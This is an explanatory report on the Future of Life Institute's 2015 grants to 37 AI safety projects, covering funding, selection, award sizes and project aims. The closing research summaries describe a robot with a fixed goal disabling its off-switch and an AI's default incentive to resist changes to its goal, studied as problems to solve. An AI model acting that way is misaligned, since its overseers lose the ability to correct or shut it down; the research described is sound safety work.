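# The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 grants to 37 AI safety projects

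## What was announced, and how the 37 projects were chosen

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity with an almost wholly volunteer staff, announced that it had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million for work on keeping artificial intelligence "robust and beneficial". The money came from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created. FLI's press release, which Kumar (2015) posted as *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, singled out six examples:

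- three projects on AI systems that learn what people prefer by observing their behavior, including work at UC Berkeley and Oxford;
- a project by Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values;
- Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon University on AI systems that explain their decisions;
- a study by Michael Webb of Stanford on keeping the economic effects of AI beneficial;
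- Heather Roff's study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", so that a person and not a machine effectively decides on their use;
- a new Oxford-Cambridge research center on AI policy.

These account for eight of the 37. FLI planned to fund the teams for up to three years, with most projects starting by September.

FLI announced that it "plans to award" the money, and its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, wrote of teams "recommended for funding" in a note that day (Tegmark (2015), *And the winners are…*). The payments came from a donor-advised fund, an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that FLI advised. In July the recipients still had to be checked, and multi-year teams had to earn each further year's money with a progress report. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) told applicants that the committee would probably reduce or end some grants along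 the way.

### The conference, the letter and the pledge

The program began at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for the conference. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the attendance as 79. AI researchers from universities and companies met with economists, lawyers and philosophers, without press present. Musk spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, was science or fiction.

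The meeting produced an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. The signatories wanted researchers to work on the benefits and reliability of AI as well as its power, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). By the end of the year FLI had over 8,600 signatures.

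Musk's pledge of $10 million became public on 15 January. He said he made it because of the letter, in which leading AI researchers said that safety mattered, and because he agreed with them (Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

### From 300 proposals to 37

FLI issued its request for proposals a week later, on 22 January, and first proposals were due on 1 March. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in two categories. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small team for up to three years. Center grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a research center on AI policy and forecasting.

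Every proposal had to be "topical", meaning that the research aimed to make AI more robust or more beneficial. Work that only made AI more capable was ineligible. Priority went to research that would help keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than it was at the time. This research could either study advanced future systems or solve a present-day problem that was likely to be a first step toward solving the long-term one.

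To be "impactful", a proposal needed a high expected benefit per dollar, so the cheaper of two equally good proposals would score higher. Reviewers were to weigh several factors, including scientific merit, the team's qualifications, tight budgeting, and the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding.

FLI also wanted projects that would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and vice versa. It warned that it would reject applicants who were "fishing for money" by relabeling existing research programs. It expected roughly 50% of the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education, though the quality of applications could change those shares.

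The first stage required only a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV. Investigators needed no academic credentials. On 30 March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had requested a total of about $100 million, which FLI later gave as $105 million. Reviewers had picked roughly the strongest quarter, or about 75 applicants, to write full proposals by 17 May. These were up to 15 pages long for a project and 20 for a center, and included a detailed budget and a list of the team's other funding.

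Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A panel met in late June to decide the awards and could adjust budgets. FLI announced the grants within days. It counted 16 grant reviewers in its annual report.

About 12% of applicants won grants, but the awards totaled only about 7% of the money requested in the first round. That round eliminated a larger share of applicants than the second, in which around half of those remaining got a grant. The average first-round request was around $350,000 and the average award around $190,000, so either the panel favored smaller projects or applicants reduced their budgets between rounds, both of which FLI had encouraged.

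### The money, and the $4 million held back

Musk contributed at most $6 million to this round, and FLI had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Any one- or two-year project therefore left a gap in later years' spending. If FLI had spent half of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects, for example, only $1 million of continuing work would have remained in each of the next two years, and $2 million of the $6 million would have gone unspent.

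Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 eased the problem, because it could go to shorter projects without upsetting the yearly sums. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start and told FLI around May to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the June panel meeting and chose an amount that would cover every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the award to August, a month after the announcement. Howie Lempel, the program officer in charge, also reworked budgets so that some shorter projects could spread their funding over a longer period.

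A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy wrote in a follow-up that about eight of the 37 winners had been "below the bar" when it decided to recommend its grant. It was not sure that all eight would have gone unfunded without its grant, because FLI might have kept some of them by trimming other teams' grants.

FLI also published the same press release under the title *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The $11 million included the $7 million for the 37 teams and $4 million of Musk's pledge that FLI was reserving for whichever areas emerged as most promising. The donors were Musk ($10 million) and Open Philanthropy ($1.2 million).

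Half of the reserve can be traced to a second competition, which FLI opened in December 2017. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) limited it to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 applicants asked for $47 million, and ten received awards worth $2 million in total. The success rate was under 6%, less than half that of 2015. Two of the 2015 winners, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford, won again. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirmed that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million.

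That makes $8 million. The published records of the two rounds don't show where the other $2 million went. Some of FLI's 2018 spending still went to first-round teams, but FLI didn't say how much, and those payments may have been the last instalments of the original $6 million.

### Open Philanthropy's view of the process

Open Philanthropy, the second funder, gives the fullest account of how the competition ran in its August 2015 write-up of its grant and a later follow-up. It saw every proposal and the panel's written reports, which no outsider did. But it had taken part in the process it was judging, and FLI staff reviewed both texts before publication.

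In 2015 Open Philanthropy praised the quality of the applications, thought the panel was strong, and agreed with its decisions. It saw no undue preference for mainstream academics or for people already working on AI safety.

The complaints were mostly about communication. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Others did not know whether or when to negotiate with their institutions over the 15% cap on overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general running costs. Open Philanthropy blamed a tight schedule and too little advice from people who had run such competitions in AI.

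Open Philanthropy thought the advice on budgets did more damage. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a longer copy of the same write-up, reproduces the e-mail that FLI sent to applicants. FLI told them that a request for $250,000 was far more likely to succeed than one for $500,000, and that a request for $100,000 was markedly more likely still. It urged them to do whatever they could to cut costs. Open Philanthropy summarized this as advice that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which is slightly stronger than what the e-mail said. Several applicants said they were thinking of withdrawing because a long proposal hardly seemed worth the effort for a small sum. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

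Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure had contributed to the withdrawals, and that it might also help explain why few of the winning projects were on deep learning, the study of many-layered neural networks. This was a guess, since Open Philanthropy never discussed the withdrawals with the people who withdrew.

Open Philanthropy also had friction with FLI, which was both a partner in choosing good research and a charity asking for money. Open Philanthropy felt that the second role sometimes interfered with the first. After the first round, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led it to expect. It had also expected more time to review the press release, a misunderstanding for which it took the blame.

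Dario Amodei, an AI researcher and technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or had already withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. If so, four of the 37 awards depended on his advocacy, and proposals that the first screening would have dropped won 40% of the time, not far below the rate of about half for all finalists. Ten is a small number, but this suggests that the first screening, which was based on a few hundred words per proposal, rejected some proposals about as good as those it kept.

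### Winners with ties to FLI

Several winners sat on the scientific advisory board of FLI, the charity that chose them. The January pledge announcement named the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi as members. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* listed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as a member that month, along with Musk. Russell and Rossi each won a project grant, and Bostrom won the only center grant.

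The center grant had the most ties to the program's funders and organizers. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) named Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER in Cambridge as its two recipients. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI, and CSER (2015) described Musk as one of its advisers. GiveWell disclosed that Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, was "highly involved in administering" the competition. It also disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's and still a research associate at the institute.

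The January conference shows how small the field was. The caption to the group photograph in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 13 of the 37 eventual winners, along with Musk, Dewey and Lempel. Some overlap was inevitable, since FLI had invited the people most interested in the subject and then asked for proposals on it.

No conflict-of-interest rule for the competition is public. FLI promised confidential expert review "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies", but neither the request for proposals nor the F.A.Q. covers what a reviewer or organizer with ties to an applicant had to do. The 2018 call doesn't cover this either. Under a related rule, FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each investigator or "closely associated group of applicants". MIRI nonetheless won two grants, under different investigators, and FLI did not explain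 how it interpreted the phrase.

Nothing in the record shows that Russell, Rossi or Bostrom helped judge proposals, and advisory board members don't necessarily have a say over grants. But outsiders can't rule out that they did, because FLI kept its external reviewers' names secret, which it called standard practice, and published no list of who recused themselves from which decisions.

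## The awards by size, field and institution

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the amounts in *Making a Difference*, its annual report for 2015. The report lists 32 project grants, one center grant and four conference and education grants. The table below lists all 37 by size. FLI did not label them by field, so the fields in the last column follow a rule explained further down.

| Investigator | Institution | Short title | Recommended amount | Field |
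|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Strategic Research Center for AI | $1,500,000 | Policy |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 | Computer science |
| Francesca Rossi | University of Padova | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles | $275,000 | Computer science |
| Percy Liang | Stanford University | Predictable AI | $255,160 | Computer science |
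| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | Robust Probabilistic Inference Engines | $250,000 | Computer science |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 | Computer science |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Inferring Human Values | $227,212 | Computer science |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | How to Build Ethics into Robust AI | $200,000 | Computer science |
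| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | Robust and Transparent AI | $200,000 | Computer science |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | Mechanism Design for AI Architectures | $200,000 | Computer science |
| Andre Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | Faster Verification of Cyber-physical Systems | $200,000 | Computer science |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | Explanations for Complex AI Systems | $200,000 | Computer science |
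| Daniel Weld | University of Washington | Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning | $200,000 | Computer science |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | AI Threats to the Financial System | $200,000 | Computer science |
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA | Experience-based AI | $196,650 | Computer science |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale | Control and Responsible Innovation | $180,000 | Education |
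| Heather Roff | University of Denver | Autonomous Weapons and Meaningful Human Control | $136,918 | Law, ethics, economics |
| Brian Ziebart | University of Illinois at Chicago | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | $134,247 | Computer science |
| Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | Code of Ethics for AI | $125,000 | Law, ethics, economics |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Institute of Technology | When a Deep Network Is Going to Be Wrong | $121,642 | Computer science |
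| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Uncertainty in AI Safety | $119,670 | Policy |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents | $116,974 | Law, ethics, economics |
| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality Skills for AI Researchers | $111,757 | Education |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford University | Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties | $100,813 | Computer science |
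| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Safe Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence | $100,000 | Policy |
| Long Ouyang | Theiss Research | Democratizing Programming | $99,750 | Computer science |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | University of Melbourne | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning | $98,532 | Computer science |
| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems | $98,400 | Computer science |
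| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Summer Program in Applied Rationality | $88,050 | Education |
| Michael Webb | Stanford University | Optimal Transition to the AI Economy | $76,318 | Law, ethics, economics |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice University | AI and the Future of Work | $69,000 | Education |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 | Computer science |
| Adrian Weller | University of Cambridge | Self-Policing AI Agents | $50,000 | Computer science |
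| Katja Grace | MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 | Policy |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | Formal Verification of Reflective Reasoning | $36,750 | Computer science |
| Bart Selman | Cornell University | Scaling-up AI Systems | $24,950 | Computer science |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | Teaching AI Systems Human Values | $20,000 | Computer science |

### The total

FLI's list has no total. The project grants add up to $4,756,023 and the conference and education grants to $448,807. With the $1,500,000 center, the 37 awards come to $6,704,830. This matches none of the other published figures exactly:

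| Figure | What it describes | Difference from the list |
|---|---|---|
| About $7 million | FLI's announcement, July 2015 | about $295,000 more |
| $7.1 million | FLI's annual report for 2015 | about $395,000 more |
| $6.5 million | FLI's program page today | about $205,000 less |
| $7,186,000 | The most the two funders made available | $481,170 more |

Rounding accounts for the "about $7 million" that FLI announced, but not for two other totals. FLI printed $7.1 million in the same annual report as the list, and it now gives $6.5 million for the same 37 researchers on its program page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. FLI gave no reason for either figure.

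The listed awards total less than the funders' $7,186,000, possibly because Musk's $6 million had to be paid out evenly over three years and some of it went unspent. If the winners received all of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, the awards used only about $5.5 million of Musk's money. But Open Philanthropy didn't mention any money left over, and it presented its own grant as the solution to the problem created by the even payments.

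The $6.5 million could reflect awards that FLI later reduced or ended. Losing a single $200,000 award would be enough to explain the figure, though FLI still counts 37 recipients. FLI's page for the largest project grant, Russell's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, doesn't settle the question, because it still gives $342,727 as the "amount recommended".

FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, according to its annual report, and 89% of that went to AI research grants. These payments, mostly first instalments, came to about $2.6 million, or just under 40% of the listed total.

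### Sizes

The awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, with a median of $125,000 and a mean of about $181,000. The largest went to Bostrom's center, which received 22% of the money, more than the 18 smallest awards combined. Without that award, the mean was about $145,000. The center received the maximum allowed for a center in FLI's request for proposals, although another version of the request, on FLI's program page, gives a maximum of $2 million.

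All 32 project grants were well below the advertised maximum of $500,000. Russell's was the largest, and only two others, Rossi's and Liang's, were above $250,000. The total awarded to the projects would have funded about 16 grants of $300,000, the middle of the advertised range.

Ten project grants fell below the advertised minimum of $100,000. Three of them were just below it, at $98,400, $98,532 and $99,750, and two more awards were $100,000 and $100,813. FLI had told finalists that requests of about that size had better odds, which would explain the cluster.

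Another seven grants were exactly $200,000. FLI's list doesn't include the amounts the winners requested, so it isn't clear whether the applicants or the panel chose that figure. The panel could adjust budgets, and Open Philanthropy referred in its follow-up to a "decision to lower the average grant amount in order to fund more projects", which had worried some applicants. The small awards were therefore at least partly deliberate.

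Open Philanthropy was later surprised at how little a number of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Spread over three years, the mean award, including the center's, is also about $60,000 a year, and the median is about $42,000.

But some projects were much shorter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), one-year grants end in August 2016 and multi-year grants in August 2018. FLI's list doesn't give the length of each award, so an award that looks small can still provide a fairly normal annual budget. Grace's $49,310, for example, paid for one year of AI Impacts, a project that researches when and how advanced AI might arrive. AI Impacts expected this sum, together with $8,700 from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, to cover a part-time researcher until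 September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the website. Grace's award provided more per year than the median award would if spread over three years.

### Fields

In its request for proposals, FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, education, and a group made up of law, ethics and economics. To compare this with the outcome, the table of awards assigns each one to a field by its main intended product:

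- Algorithms, software and proofs about them count as computer science.
- Forecasts and strategy count as policy, because FLI's request described the topic for centers as "AI policy, including forecasting".
- Work on legal rules, ethical standards or economic effects counts as law, ethics and economics.
- Everything FLI listed as a conference or education grant counts as education.

| Field | Expected share | Awards | Amount | Actual share | Share with three projects moved |
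|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% | 51% |
| Policy | 20% | 4 | $1,768,980 | 26% | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 4 | $455,210 | 7% | 16% |
| Education | 15% | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | 7% |

The last column shows how much the shares depend on three borderline projects. Conitzer's team planned to build moral judgment into software, using philosophy and psychology as well as computer science. Parkes's project drew on mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants. Wellman's project was about the financial system. Each received $200,000, or 3% of the money. If all three count as law, ethics and economics, the shares for that group and for computer science are both within about a percentage point of what FLI expected. The awards are therefore weak evidence that the panel favored computer science over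 the other disciplines. The titles of Rossi's and Weld's projects also mention ethics, and moving those two as well would reduce computer science's share to 44%.

The line between policy and law is just as unclear. Asaro's study of legal liability was to end in policy recommendations, and Roff's work on weapons could also be classed as policy. If both were moved to policy, it would have six awards and 30% of the money, and law, ethics and economics would have only 3%. Open Philanthropy also counted six "policy- and strategy-related projects", but didn't name them.

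The center accounts for almost all of policy's large share. The other three policy awards total $268,980, or 4% of the money. If the panel had rejected the center and left the other awards unchanged, policy would have received about 5% of a smaller total, a quarter of the share FLI expected.

Education fell short however the grants are classified. Its share reaches 7% only if it includes the $249,000 for Wallach's expert workshops and Vardi's one-day summit in Washington on AI and work. The two awards for teaching reasoning skills, Salamon's and Steinhardt's, come to 3%. The rejected proposals are confidential, so the shortfall could be due to either few applications or weak ones.

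### Institutions and countries

The winners listed 26 affiliations. Oxford University had three awards worth $1,852,212, or 28% of the money, and Stanford had five worth $770,341, or 11%. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley followed with about $400,000 each. Oxford's lead depends on the center, which FLI listed entirely under Oxford although it was a joint project with Cambridge. Without it, Oxford would have $352,212, less than half of Stanford's total.

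The listed affiliation doesn't always show where the work took place. FLI listed Wallach under Yale, but the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, proposed the workshops and hosted the first of them. Steinhardt, then a Stanford doctoral student, won his award for a summer program that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran. In its request for proposals, FLI offered to direct some applicants to organizations that could administer a grant for them.

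Seven awards, worth $750,487 or 11% of the money, went to five small nonprofits outside the universities. MIRI and Theiss Research won two each, and CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs won one each. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. It mentioned the grants for CFAR and its summer program separately. FLI had limited the competition to academic and other nonprofit institutions, so no company won a grant. This rule excluded the laboratories of Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, whose research leaders or founders had signed the January letter.

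Recipients in the United States received 28 awards and 61% of the money, and those in the United Kingdom received six awards and 31%. Without the center, the British share would be 11%. Italy, Switzerland and Australia had one award each. That makes five countries, but FLI counted six, on three continents, without naming them. The list gives only each team's lead investigator, so FLI may have included a co-investigator's country.

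### The scale of the program

The awards were large by the standards of the field in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) gave budget or revenue figures for only two of the organizations working on these risks. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The other organizations, including FLI, were too new to have figures. Together, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had about $2.2 million a year, the same as the yearly average of the 37 awards if they are spread over three years.

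*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the AI Impacts website, put spending on AI safety at $3.3 million in 2015, roughly double the year before. FLI's awards, at $2.2 million a year, equaled about two-thirds of the 2015 figure. The comparison is rough because some of the 37 projects were only loosely about AI safety.

By 2026 the sums were far larger. That February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced the first 60 winners of an international fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About 7.5% succeeded, compared with 12% in FLI's competition. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition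 to safeguard AI development*.

The institute puts the first round at over £27 million (about $36 million) on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*. That is more than five times FLI's total, before adjusting for inflation, and averages about £450,000 per project. The average may be lower, because in February the institute gave £27 million as the total funding available, with a second round still to come. The minimum grant was £50,000, so six of FLI's 37 awards, at $50,000 or less, would have been too small for this program.

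Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has grown far more. In 2025 it expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months on a single request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was more than all 37 FLI awards combined, and Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

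Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of this depends on the organization's hiring and computing needs. The other $108 million is about 16 times what FLI awarded in 2015.

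## What the projects proposed to do, and how they were later judged

The Future of Life Institute published summaries of the winning projects when it announced the grants in July 2015. Applicants wrote the summaries to win funding, so they show what the teams intended to do, not what they achieved.

### Learning what people want

A machine with a badly chosen goal does more harm as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Several computer science projects started from this problem. One remedy is value learning, in which an AI system uses what people do or say to infer what they want.

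Stuart Russell's team at Berkeley proposed a mathematical framework based on inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that infers someone's goals from a record of their behavior. The team's cooperative version is a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person, but it doesn't initially know what the person wants.

In *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, FLI's Revathi Kumar (2016) described two early results. First, the team proved that the best way to play this game differs from doing the task as well as possible, which is what the older technique assumes people do. The second result was that a robot with a fixed goal will disable its off-switch, while a robot that is unsure of the person's goal has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it is evidence that the robot's plan is bad. A robot that became wrongly certain of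 what people want would lose that reason.

Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, looked for a middle way between AI systems that leave every decision to a person and systems that pursue a goal alone. The first kind is safe but slow and expensive, while the second is fast but dangerous when the goal is wrong. Christiano's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a system that does what a human operator would have done if involved. It could still cause harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and the operator might not understand the task well enough to judge it. By October 2016, Christiano was studying how people could use AI systems to evaluate more advanced ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* (2016).

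### A worked example: the procrastinator

Owain Evans of Oxford addressed a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning. The technique usually assumes that people choose well apart from random errors, but many human errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, an algorithm that makes this assumption would infer that they want to smoke.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built one such bias, hyperbolic discounting, into the algorithm. A cost or reward *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

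The same formula can produce procrastination. Suppose that Ann can fill in a tax form on Monday or on Tuesday, the last day. The work costs her 10 units of effort, and a refund worth 18 arrives the day after she does it. The refund is worth the effort, but with *k* = 1 her options look like this:

| | Do it on Monday | Do it on Tuesday | Never do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from Monday | −10 + 18/2 = −1 | −10/2 + 18/3 = +1 | 0 |
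| Seen from Tuesday | no longer possible | −10 + 18/2 = −1 | 0 |

On Monday Ann puts the form off and sets an alarm for Tuesday. On Tuesday she turns off the alarm and misses the deadline.

An observer who assumes that Ann is perfectly rational and doesn't discount at all will conclude that the refund is worth less than 10 to her, since otherwise she would have completed the form. The observer has to dismiss the alarm as a slip.

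An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the alarm and the missed deadline. If the refund's value is *b*, Ann gave up on Tuesday because *b*/2 was less than 10, so *b* is less than 20. She set the alarm because on Monday she expected to complete the form, so *b*/3 was more than 10/2, and *b* is more than 15. The observer correctly concludes that the refund is worth the effort to Ann.

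This works even if the observer doesn't know *k*. For any *k* above zero, the alarm implies that *b* is more than 10(1 + 2*k*)/(1 + *k*), which is always more than 10. But the size of the preference remains uncertain. It lies between 13.3 and 15 if *k* is 0.5, and between 16.7 and 30 if *k* is 2.

The example also depends on Ann setting the alarm. She is what Evans and his co-authors call a "naive" agent, who doesn't foresee her change of mind. A "sophisticated" Ann would have known on Monday that she would give up on Tuesday, and wouldn't have set an alarm. She would have behaved just like someone who didn't want the refund. Several different preferences can lead to the same behavior, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) still described as a central difficulty nine years later.

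In the 2015 paper's main test, about temptation, a simulated diner ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided the donuts. A model without the bias inferred that the diner preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people share the model's conclusion, but it counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

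Evans had also promised tests on real-world data, but the early papers used small grid worlds. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, described a second paper that did cover procrastination. That paper found that algorithms that assume optimal choices can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Unfamiliar objects, explanations and proofs

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers never anticipated. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object, for example, will assign any image to one of them. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect when something was unfamiliar, act cautiously and request human help. The algorithms would first rule out actions with unsafe outcomes, and only then maximize utility. A system that only maximized expected utility might take an action with a small risk of disaster if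 the potential gain were large enough.

Early experiments confirmed the problem. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that as one standard algorithm got more training data, it became very confident that objects of new kinds belonged to the kinds it had been trained on.

In 2018 the team presented a method that could be guaranteed, with high probability, to detect a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, such as 99%. It gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Nobody has examples of every unfamiliar thing, so the team set the threshold using an unlabeled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of it was unfamiliar.

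Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 objects in a sample are unfamiliar, and that 2% of familiar objects score above a certain threshold. About 18 of the 900 familiar objects should then score above it. If 117 objects do, about 99 of them must be unfamiliar, so the threshold catches about 99% of the unfamiliar objects. The guarantee fails if the estimate of 100 is too low. If the estimate is too high, the threshold ends up lower than necessary, which is safe but causes more false alarms. At that point the method only classified images, and the team had not yet tried it on a robot or a car.

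Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon proposed robots that could answer questions about why they had done something. Her team planned to generate the explanations from logs of what mobile service robots and drones had sensed and done. By 2016 the team had published a way to vary the explanations for different listeners.

Two projects relied on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a stated specification. Andre Platzer, also at Carnegie Mellon, had already used his tool KeYmaera to analyze the safety of ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The analysis took considerable effort, which was worthwhile for a system used worldwide but would not be for most others. He proposed to reduce the effort such proofs require for machines that AI controls.

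Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed software that would turn a probabilistic model of the world into a program for updating beliefs, along with a proof that the program obeyed the laws of probability. The proof would not show that the model was accurate, so the program could reason correctly from false assumptions.

### The dispute over proofs

FLI also funded both sides of a disagreement about whether proofs could keep a self-improving AI safe.

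Benja Fallenstein's team at MIRI planned to study "corrigible" agents, which accept correction. By default, an AI system has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its goal, because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current one. The team proposed to develop toy models of agents without this incentive and to search for formal foundations. It compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets in 1903, long before anyone could build one that reached space.

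Ramana Kumar of Cambridge took on the narrower problem of how an agent can trust a rewritten version of itself. A cautious agent should rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe, so the agent can't be sure that its successor's proofs are reliable. Other researchers had sketched partial solutions on paper, and Kumar proposed to implement them in software.

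Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA thought this approach was a mistake. In his published abstract, he argued that proofs rest on idealized assumptions about the world, that the same logical obstacle makes self-improving machines lose trust in their successors, and that finding provably good changes would take enormous foresight or an impossibly long search. He proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that experience supports. As the machines grew, people would put them under pressure to see whether they kept to their constraints.

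Both sides accepted that the logical obstacle was real. Steunebrink's alternative avoids it, but a machine can pass every test its makers think of and still fail in a situation they didn't foresee. The weakness of Fallenstein's and Kumar's projects was that even a successful proof about a toy agent might not apply to a real one.

### Ethics, law, weapons and the economy

Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke wanted to build an AI system that could make plausible moral judgments. Most AI systems weighed only the consequences of an action, whereas people also care about rights, promises, family roles and motives. The team planned to use moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning to find the relevant factors, and game theory and voting theory to weigh them. It also hoped that people would use the system to correct their own biases. That would be difficult if the system learned from the same biased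 judgments, because the team would need an independent way to decide which were mistakes.

Peter Asaro of The New School studied who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. The system's makers may not have been able to predict what it would do, and the system itself can't be held liable because it isn't a legal person. He promised a book with recommendations for policymakers.

Heather Roff's team at the University of Denver planned to define "meaningful human control" of weapons, a phrase governments had adopted without agreeing on what it meant. The team also planned to publish a free dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, showing which functions were already automatic and how people controlled them. Article 36, an advocacy organization, would take the results to diplomats.

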